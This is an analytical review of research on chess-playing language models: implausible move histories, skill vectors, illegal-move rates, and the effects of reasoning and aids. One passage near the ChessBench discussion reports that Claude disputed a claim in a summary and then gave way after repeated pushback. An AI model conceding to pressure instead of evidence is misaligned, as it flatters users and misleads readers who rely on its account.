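In September 2023, Carlini tested whether a strange game record alone makes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play worse. He kept the position the same and changed only the moves that led to it.

### Carlini's puzzle test

Carlini tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on chess puzzles from Lichess, in which the solver must find the best line of play from a position in a real game. The puzzle database gives each position as a FEN, but the model plays well only when it continues a full game record, so Carlini traced puzzles back to their games and gave the model all the moves up to the puzzle. Carlini searched roughly 0.1% of Lichess games and found several thousand puzzles this way. To pass, the model had to find every move of the solution while a program played the opponent's replies.

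Carlini then used a program called proofgame, which finds a legal sequence of moves leading to a given position. These sequences look nothing like normal games. In his example, a player leaves the queen where a pawn can take it, promotes a pawn to a knight and then gives the knight away. The final position is the same as in the real game, but the model did only half as well on the puzzles when given sequences like this.

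A difference in length might explain part of the gap. Carlini doesn't report whether the implausible sequences were longer than the real games. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on converting 10,000 Lichess games, cut to between 5 and 50 moves, from PGN to FEN. The model's accuracy fell sharply as the games got longer.

### When the route matters under the rules

Chess players call it a transposition when different moves lead to the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of 1. d4 d5 2. c4 and 1. c4 d5 2. d4. A player who used only the rules and the position would play equally well after both, and Carlini knew of no other chess program whose play depended on how a position was reached.

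A few rules do depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved and gone back to its starting square can no longer castle. An en passant capture is legal only on the turn right after the enemy pawn's two-square advance. A player can also claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if both sides make fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A FEN covers most of this history, but as Walker and Lyons point out, it omits the earlier positions needed to judge repetition.

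These details can matter a great deal to a program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an attempt to save computation by reusing a network's evaluation whenever different moves led to the same arrangement of pieces. Once the program also required castling rights, en passant, the move counter and repetition history to match, most of the apparent matches disappeared, and reuse saved less than 0.2% of evaluations. But few puzzles depend on castling, en passant or a draw claim, so these rules could hardly halve a model's score.

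### Two explanations

Carlini suggests that the model may be adapting to the players' apparent skill. It predicts the next move in a game record, and absurd moves are a sign of weak players. The most likely next move is then one a weak player would make, which often misses the solution. His alternative explanation is that the odd moves make the model lose track of the position.

The two explanations predict different errors. Weak players make many bad moves, but their recorded games contain almost no illegal ones, so a model that imitates them should play badly but legally. A model that tracks the board incorrectly should sometimes try to move a piece that isn't there or move through one it has misplaced. It should also make legal mistakes, since most moves remain legal when a single piece is out of place. Legal mistakes therefore fit both explanations, but additional illegal moves suggest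 that the model is tracking the board less accurately.

| Test | If the model infers weak players | If board tracking is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Count illegal moves | About as many as in ordinary games | More than in ordinary games |
| Examine the legal mistakes | Typical of weak players | Sensible on a slightly different board |
| Raise the model's internal estimate of the players' skill | Much of the lost strength returns | Little of it returns |
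| Add the correct position in FEN | Little change | Large improvement, if the model can read FEN |

Carlini's score can't distinguish between the explanations, because the model fails a puzzle whether its move is illegal or just wrong. In Acher's games with the same model, only two of 73 random openings led to an illegal move, which favours the first explanation. But those openings had only ten random moves, and probably disrupted the model less than a whole game of implausible moves would.

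When Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, the model replied with a bad but legal move, Ke7. The move is legal because the pawn has left e7, but it blocks Black's queen and dark-squared bishop and gives up castling. The model copied White's king move even though the prompt's header named Kasparov and Carlsen, two of the strongest players ever.

Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, another leading grandmaster, have played these same moves against each other, so the model may have replied Ke7 because it had learned the joke or even memorised the game, rather than because it inferred that the players were weak. Reaching the same position by a different route, such as 1. e3 e6 2. e4 e5 3. Ke2, would help to test this. If Ke7 became much less likely, the original reply must have depended on the familiar text.

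The moves that led to a position can help a model predict what a human will play next. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that imitates human players. In the first ten plies, a version that saw only the position predicted 39.5% of moves correctly, compared with 52.1% for the full version, which also saw the preceding moves. The full model is also "time-aware", so clock times may have contributed to the gain. If a model's predictions differ between two routes to the same position, that alone doesn't show that it has lost track of the board.

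### Karvonen's skill vector

Karvonen tested the first explanation on Chess-GPT, the pair of small networks whose internal board he had read with probes. He reasoned that a network trained on games by players of many strengths would predict moves better if it estimated how good the players were. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* describes how he derived a skill vector, a list of 512 numbers that represents the difference between strong and weak play:

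1. Run the network on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and record its activations between turns 25 and 35.
2. Average the activations for each group, then subtract the weak average from the strong one.
3. While the network plays, add a small multiple of the result to its activations in several layers.

The activations x become x + αv, where v is the skill vector and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α should make the network play worse.

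Karvonen had the networks play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with a draw counted as half a win:

| Network and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
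| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector recovered about half of what each network had lost after the random moves. The vector is the same in every game, so it can't carry information about where the pieces are. The networks must already have had much of this ability without using it, as the first explanation predicts. In normal games the vector helped only a little. Karvonen thinks this is because the players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, so the networks were already predicting the moves of players stronger than themselves.

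He also trained a probe to classify players as weak (rated below 1550) or strong (rated above 2050). It classified the player as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings. This supports the same explanation, but the probe had only two options, and games with random openings resemble neither group in its training data.

Random openings might pull any match towards an even score, however the players choose their moves. Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, tested this by playing two levels of Stockfish against each other. The stronger level scored 81.2% both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. This effect could lower a winning score only to 50%, so it could not explain a fall from 69.6% to 16.7%.

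*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that a model can play below its ability. The researchers studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings. They selected positions where Maia-2 blundered when given low ratings but found the best move when given high ones, and used probes to test whether it still represented 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

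Maia-2 therefore still has most of the knowledge it needs when it imitates a weak player. But it receives the ratings as an input, whereas in Carlini's explanation a model must infer them from the moves. It also receives the board directly, so the study can't show how odd moves affect board tracking.

### What the vector leaves unexplained

About half of the lost strength did not return. In a March 2024 post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that the networks may play poorly in games unlike their training data, or that a better method might recover more of the strength. His method is crude, and using too large a multiple of the vector makes the network produce illegal moves and random characters.

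According to the post, a good predictor would continue a random opening with "legal, low skill moves". Karvonen reports win rates after random openings but not how often the unmodified networks moved illegally, so his experiment tests only the prediction of low skill. In an earlier post, he listed the cause of the network's illegal moves as a question for future work.

The later tests by Balogh and Jelasity count against the first half. Their model, trained on the same Lichess games, failed more often against almost every opponent as the random openings grew longer. Imitating weak players shouldn't directly produce illegal moves, but it might do so indirectly, because weak players are probably harder to predict. A model imitating them may spread its probability over more legal moves, which makes it easier for an illegal move to become the most probable one. Comparing how often the model makes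 illegal moves after random openings with and without the skill vector would test this.

Walker and Lyons provide better evidence that odd moves damage board tracking. Their networks output the board position instead of a move, so playing strength doesn't affect the results. One of their largest networks, a Gated DeltaNet, got 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 1.29% in random games of the same lengths. Every individual move in the random games also occurred in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the difference. But the final positions were unusual too, so this test, unlike Carlini's, doesn't isolate the effect of the moves that led to them.

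A model may also make an illegal move when a probe finds an accurate board. Balogh and Jelasity examined illegal moves made against an opponent that tried to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. For the Lichess model, only about 19% of these moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. (This follows the caption of their table; the main text defines the figure the opposite way, which would contradict their conclusion.) The board the probe found therefore can't explain most of the illegal moves, though the probe read only the last layer.

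A small experiment on Chess-GPT shows that changing only the text can cause illegal moves. SAN marks a check with a plus sign, as in Bb5+. In the undated post *Checking out models*, Yusuf describes how a team at a research bootcamp removed these signs from games in which the king was now in check. The moves and the position stayed the same, but the share of legal replies from the 8-layer network fell from 99.3% to 57.6%. Removing the "x" that marks a capture reduced legal moves less, from 99.1% to 89.6%.

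The network had evidently learned to use the plus sign as a shortcut for telling whether the king was in check. After further training on 10,000 games without plus signs, it made legal moves 92.2% of the time when the signs were missing. This result isn't directly comparable with Carlini's, because a missing plus sign gives the model false information. Still, it shows that a model can rely on features of the text that usually reveal the position, and such shortcuts could also fail when the moves themselves are unusual.

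### Related tests since 2023

No direct replication of Carlini's experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is the "sequence compression" measure that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

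The Othello network trained on championship games failed this test for most pairs of openings that reached the same board, while the one trained on synthetic games did well. But the measure counts any difference as a failure, even if both continuations are legal. A model would fail if it gave a poor but legal move a probability of 2% after one route and 0.5% after the other. A model that inferred from the two routes that the players were different could therefore fail without making an illegal move.

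*ChessArena* tested in 2025 whether giving a model the past moves as well as the current board improved its results. Most results changed by only 1% to 5%, but the past moves did help when they were written in PGN and the model wasn't given a list of legal moves. The test used the moves actually played, so it doesn't show whether an implausible history would have made the results worse.

A language model could pick up signs of weak play from the text while also losing track of the pieces. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a similar case, with separate predictors for players of different skill levels. Each predictor looks at no more than four tokens of history, contains no information about the board, and can return illegal moves.

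### The position after 1. h3

The position after 1. h3 is one pawn step from the starting position, the most familiar one in chess. The rare part is mainly the written sequence. Neither of Carlini's explanations gives much reason to expect Bh5, because weak players don't play it on move one, when it is illegal, and a model has very little to track after one pawn move.

If a model treats 1. h3 as a sign of weak players, this should instead affect which legal reply it chooses. It should then favour e5, the usual reply among weak players, and adding a skill vector should make d5, which stronger players choose, more likely.

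Carlini's method can also directly test for a habit of answering h3 with Bh5. The moves 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Ng1 Ng8 3. h3 lead to the same position as 1. h3, with the same castling rights and the same twenty legal replies. Bh5 is illegal here, but in some other games it is legal by move three. If a model gave Bh5 more probability here than after 1. h3, the difference would come from the move number or the earlier text, because the board is identical.

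The sequences 1. h3 e5 2. e4 and 1. e4 e5 2. h3 also reach the same position at the same move number. Bh5 is illegal after both because Black's bishops are still on c8 and f8, and neither shares a diagonal with h5. Only the second sequence ends with h3, so a model with the habit of answering h3 with Bh5 should give Bh5 more probability there. If the rare opening had damaged board tracking, illegal moves should be more common after the first.

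## Recent models on familiar and unfamiliar positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker ran nearly the reverse of Carlini's experiment, leaving out the moves and varying how familiar the position was. They tested models ranging from GPT-3.5, released in March 2023, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

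### Three kinds of position

They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions come from the openings of master games. A program searched outwards from the starting position and kept those that occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games.
- Random-play positions arise after ten random moves by each side. None of them is in the database.
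- Scattered positions have the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

Each model received the position in FEN and had to return its best move in both UCI notation and SAN, followed by a justification of up to three sentences. Because the move comes first, the justification can't help the model find it. The researchers queried the GPT models in September and October 2025 and the other two in March 2026. The table gives the share of illegal answers:

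| Model | Common | Random play | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use moves written in UCI, and the other two rows use SAN. The notation makes some difference. Over all three sets, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave illegal moves in 29.7% of positions with UCI and 33.8% with SAN.

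Newer GPT models improved most in familiar positions. In scattered positions, nearly all the progress came with GPT-4o, and the further drop from 67.6% to 65.0% with GPT-5 could be chance. Pleiss and colleagues see diminishing returns across generations. However, three models are few for judging a trend, and GPT-5 was limited to minimal reasoning, so the results don't show whether fuller reasoning, a feature GPT-4o lacked, would help.

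With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets. The absence of errors in 500 random-play positions suggests a true illegal-move rate below about 0.6%. GPT-5 also used far more text, averaging about 3,400 tokens for a common position and 17,000 for a scattered one.

### Does the rise show memorisation?

The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a model that had learned them should not break them more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues therefore infer that the models rely on patterns tied to familiar positions. They treat illegal moves as better evidence of this than weak moves, since good moves may be harder to find in unfamiliar positions.

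But the same rules can take more work to apply when the king is in check, because most moves that are normally available become illegal. The side to move was in check in 270 of the 500 scattered positions. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave illegal moves in 21.9% of those (about 59) and in 0.9% of the other 230 (about two). It could apply the rules to pieces scattered at random, but it was much less reliable when in check.

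Check explains only part of the pattern for models that answer without reasoning. Without the positions in check, GPT-4o's rate still rises from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% on scattered boards. Check also explains very little of the rise between the common and random-play sets. Claude's rate rose by about 15 percentage points and GPT-5's by 18, but only 17 random-play positions had the king in check, which could add at most 3.4 points.

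The two sets also differ in other ways. Most common positions are only a few moves into the game, with many pieces still on their starting squares, so a model could find a legal move in most of them by playing a standard developing move. A set of new positions from sensible human games would have helped to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of being past the opening. Pleiss and colleagues argue that nobody can fully separate the two, because looking unlike human games is part of what makes a position unfamiliar. They describe their result as an association and don't claim to have isolated its cause.

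They also suggest that reasoning works mainly by amplifying memorised knowledge, but this argument is weaker. It uses centipawn loss, which measures how much worse a move is than the engine's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Illegal moves are scored as 1,000. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in common positions, 85% after random play and 65% on scattered boards. The researchers divide each reduction by the number of tokens used, which gives 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8% per 1,000 tokens.

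That measure would be lower for harder positions almost regardless of how reasoning works. A loss can't shrink by more than 100%, so even flawless play after random moves would have scored only 8.5% per 1,000 tokens. The figures before dividing by tokens show the opposite pattern, with reasoning helping most in positions that don't occur in the database at all.

A model can also rely on habit without making illegal moves. From 959 shuffled starting positions, Mészáros and colleagues' chess network opened with d2d4 or c2c4 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish. The network seems to have carried over its usual openings from normal chess to positions where much of the reason for playing them was gone, but the moves were still legal.

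### Unreadable answers, FEN and human players

Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on scattered boards includes many replies that contain no move. Pleiss and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and on 200 of the 500 scattered positions Claude started reasoning in ordinary text and hit the limit. Excluding those replies lowers the rate to 54.3%, but that isn't a fair estimate either, because Claude probably wrote its longest replies on the hardest positions. The cap hardly affected the other two sets.

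Much of GPT-3.5's trouble was probably with reading positions in FEN. It failed on 62.8% of the best-known positions in chess when given them in FEN, but *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* found failure rates of roughly 5% to 25% when the same model received the moves of a game. An unusual FEN may be even harder to read, since a tokeniser may split it into fragments the model has rarely seen. The study that used FEN tried two notations for the answer but no other notation for the position.

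No people took the test. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks on diagrams, some of which used letters instead of piece symbols. The letters slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1%. Spotting a double check on a diagram is much easier than finding a legal move from a FEN string, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do on these 1,500 positions.

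### The brittleness tests of May 2026

Ethan Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* uses chess puzzles to examine whether language models generalize or memorize. Several groups have trained language models on chess and taken high puzzle scores as a sign that the models understand the game. To compare with these models, Tang trained KinGPT, which has 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves.

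The best version of KinGPT found the right move in 84.6% of 300 checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT-Base, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games, commentary and chess websites, found it in 27.9%. Over twenty types of puzzle, KinGPT scored 70.3% and the 4-billion-parameter C1-4B scored 53.6%, though the two models were tested on different samples.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching explains most of these scores. The results show that a model can do very well on puzzles without being able to do anything else, so a high score is weak evidence of wider understanding. They don't show that KinGPT remembered the answers, because Tang kept the test positions out of its puzzle training set and the two versions trained on puzzles still gave valid moves almost every time. Those versions had learned something that carries over to new puzzles. Tang tested only puzzles, so it is unknown whether this would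 carry over to scattered boards.

The clearest sign of brittleness came when Tang added a line to the prompt stating the evaluation of the position, such as a forced mate in two. The share of valid moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama. Both are general models of similar size, and Tang says they were trained on the same text. The positions were identical, so familiarity with them can't explain either change. Results from a single prompt, like the one Pleiss and colleagues used, may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model knows the rules.

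### Illegal moves in full games, November 2026

The most recent figures come from chessbenchllm, a public leaderboard that covers models released up to November 2026. Each model receives the FEN, the moves so far, a text drawing of the board and its own earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves. It answers in UCI notation. After an illegal move it has one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The opponents are chess engines, other language models and a program that moves at random.

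As of 15 November 2026, the leading models released that autumn gave an illegal first answer on 0% to about 2% of moves when they reasoned. The leaderboard has no results for autumn models without reasoning. Among slightly older models tested without reasoning, those from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave illegal first answers on about 2.5% to 10% of moves, and several open-weight models did so on about 20% or more.

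| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Illegal first answers | Chance of one or more in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 36 | 0.2% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 4 | 1.3% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 11 | 1.8% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, none | 68 | 2.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 9 | 6.6% | 93% |
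| GPT-5.5, none | 20 | 6.9% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5, none | 11 | 19.6% | over 99% |

The last column is calculated as if every move had the same chance of being an error. Errors probably cluster in some games, which would make the true share of affected games lower. Several rows are based on very few games, and the models did not all face the same opponents.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model from 2023, is still the highest-rated non-reasoning model on the list. Its first answer was illegal on 0.4% of moves in 118 games, a lower rate than most of the newer reasoning models had.

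GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, all with little or no reasoning, have error rates in full games that fall between those Pleiss and colleagues found for common positions and random-play positions. GPT-5, for example, erred on 8.1% of moves in full games, compared with 3.0% on common positions and 21.0% on random-play positions. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with a lower rate in full games (52.2%) than on common positions (62.8%). Most positions in a full game are new, so some of the increase in the newer models' error rates after random play may simply come from leaving the opening. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard's prompt contains more information and some of its opponents play at random.

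The game log also shows that weaker models can fail early. For six games dated 2 December 2025, chessbenchllm records losses through illegal moves at lengths of two to seven. The log seems to count plies, since Black loses at even numbers and White at odd ones. If so, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, twice lost on its first move as Black. Claude Opus 4 played White in both games and had no obvious reason to choose a rare opening. A model as unreliable as Llama 3.3 70B might answer 1. h3 with an illegal move, but it would probably do the same after 1. e4.

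A separate benchmark with a similar name, ChessBench, reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal move. The available account, *ChessBench* (2026), is a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July 2026. It gives GPT-5.4 a score of 0.915, which means that at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. The summary describes this as the score of the "best model", but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest playing strength. Gemini's score is 0.810, so up to 19% of its games may have contained an illegal move.

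Claude argues in its summary that these models lack an adequate internal board. The blogger who requested the summary explains in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) that Claude first disputed this view and gave way after repeated pushback. The scores may well be right, but Claude's agreement is not further evidence that the models lack an adequate board.

### What reasoning fixes

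Reasoning lets a model work out the board and test a move in writing before answering. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.1 gave illegal first answers on 3.9% of moves without reasoning and 0.3% at its high setting. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 9.9% to 3.8%. More reasoning doesn't always reduce the rate further. GPT-5.5's rate was 6.9% without reasoning, 2.0% at its low setting and 3.2% at its highest.

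*ChessArena* has a "Bullet" mode that rejects any answer containing reasoning. Nearly all the models tested played poorly in that mode, even though they were given the board position. The errors that remain when models reason seem to involve the harder rules. Almost all of GPT-5's illegal moves on scattered boards came when it was in check.

### What a written-out board fixes

A written-out board prevents errors in which a model fails to account for an earlier capture or moves a piece from a square the piece has already left, provided the model can read the format. The model must still apply the rules. Every model in the study by Pleiss and colleagues received the full position in FEN, yet most failed on more than half of the scattered boards.

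Kolasani and colleagues measured the effect of different aids on two small reasoning models from 2025. Normally a model in their test can ask for the board and for a list of legal moves. They changed what it received and had it play 30 games against a random mover in each condition. The score counts a draw as half a win:

| What the model receives | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
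| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board on request, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

With 30 games per condition, differences of less than about 20 points could be due to chance. The scores also measure game results, not whether moves were legal. But the reasoning models in the main test almost never lost to the random mover by checkmate. They lost because they failed to give a valid answer.

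### What a list of legal moves fixes

A model given a list of legal moves only has to copy an entry. Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 25 points without the list. o4-mini scored higher without it, perhaps because it had one less request to handle, though the difference may be chance.

A list of legal moves can't prevent mistakes in copying or formatting. *ChessArena* gave most of its models a list because they couldn't play properly without it, and several still gave illegal moves more than 5% of the time. In the main test by Kolasani and colleagues, models could ask for the list at any time, but those without reasoning still lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid answer, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models.

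The largest reported effect is also the hardest to interpret. According to Claude's summary of *ChessBench*, giving "Claude Opus" a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary doesn't give the model version or the prompt. On chessbenchllm, every version of Claude Opus from 4 onwards gave a legal first answer on at least 88% of moves without a list, so the 8% must come from a very different test. Even with the list, 27% of the model's moves in *ChessBench* were not legal, so it has some problem besides working out the rules.

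### What a chess program fixes

A chess program can check each answer and reject illegal ones. *Generalization or Memorization?* measures the effect of extra tries separately from that of the program's feedback. RedPajama gave a valid move in 19.3% of puzzle positions on its first try and in 50.8% when it had up to ten tries. When the program also rejected bad answers and replied with the legal moves, the figure rose to 95.3%. Feedback made little difference to ChessGPT-Base, which reached 99.5% with up to ten tries without feedback and 98.3% with it.

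Checking a model's moves keeps illegal ones off the board, but the model may never produce a legal one. OpenLLaMA still had no valid answer in 18.7% of positions after ten tries with feedback. Having the program generate the legal moves for the model to choose from avoids this problem. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that Pleiss and colleagues used for comparison, made no illegal moves even on scattered boards. Like CHSM8, it chooses only among legal moves, so its perfect record doesn't show how well a network generalises.

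### Tests of rare first moves

The position after 1. h3 is not in any of the three sets that Pleiss and colleagues used. At the tournament rate, it would occur about 190 times in the Masters database, which is too few for the common set, but it is far more ordinary than the positions in the other two sets. About 25 of the 500 random-play games should have begun with 1. h3, but the first position given to the model came 19 plies later.

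More importantly, their prompt gives the position as a FEN, which leaves out the supposed cause of the error. The FEN after 1. h3 is "rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/7P/PPPPPPP1/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1". It doesn't contain the text "h3", so it can't trigger a habit of writing Bh5 after h3. 1. h3 is mainly a rare sequence of moves, which their study of rare positions doesn't test.

No published test appears to report how the models of autumn 2026 answer a bare "1. h3". The research group Epoch AI has a chess benchmark in which every game starts with six random moves by each side. Stockfish then plays on, and the model has to find the best move in a later position. The benchmark scores the model's choice of move in that position, so it doesn't measure how often models reply illegally to a strange opening.

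Some existing games could give a partial answer. In the main test by Kolasani and colleagues, more than 50 models each played 30 games against a White player that moved at random, and the researchers have released the games. About 75 of them should have started with 1. h3. However, the models could see the board but not the moves, so these games have the same drawback as a FEN.

The random mover's games on chessbenchllm are a closer test, because models on that leaderboard are also given the moves in SAN. It has played 2,003 games and won 1,458, presumably in large part because its opponents forfeited. If it had White in half of its games, about 50 began with 1. h3. The models answer in UCI notation, so a copied bishop retreat would appear in the records as g4h5. Even if none of those 50 replies was a bishop move, the true rate could be as high as 6%, and higher for a model that is given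 only the moves.
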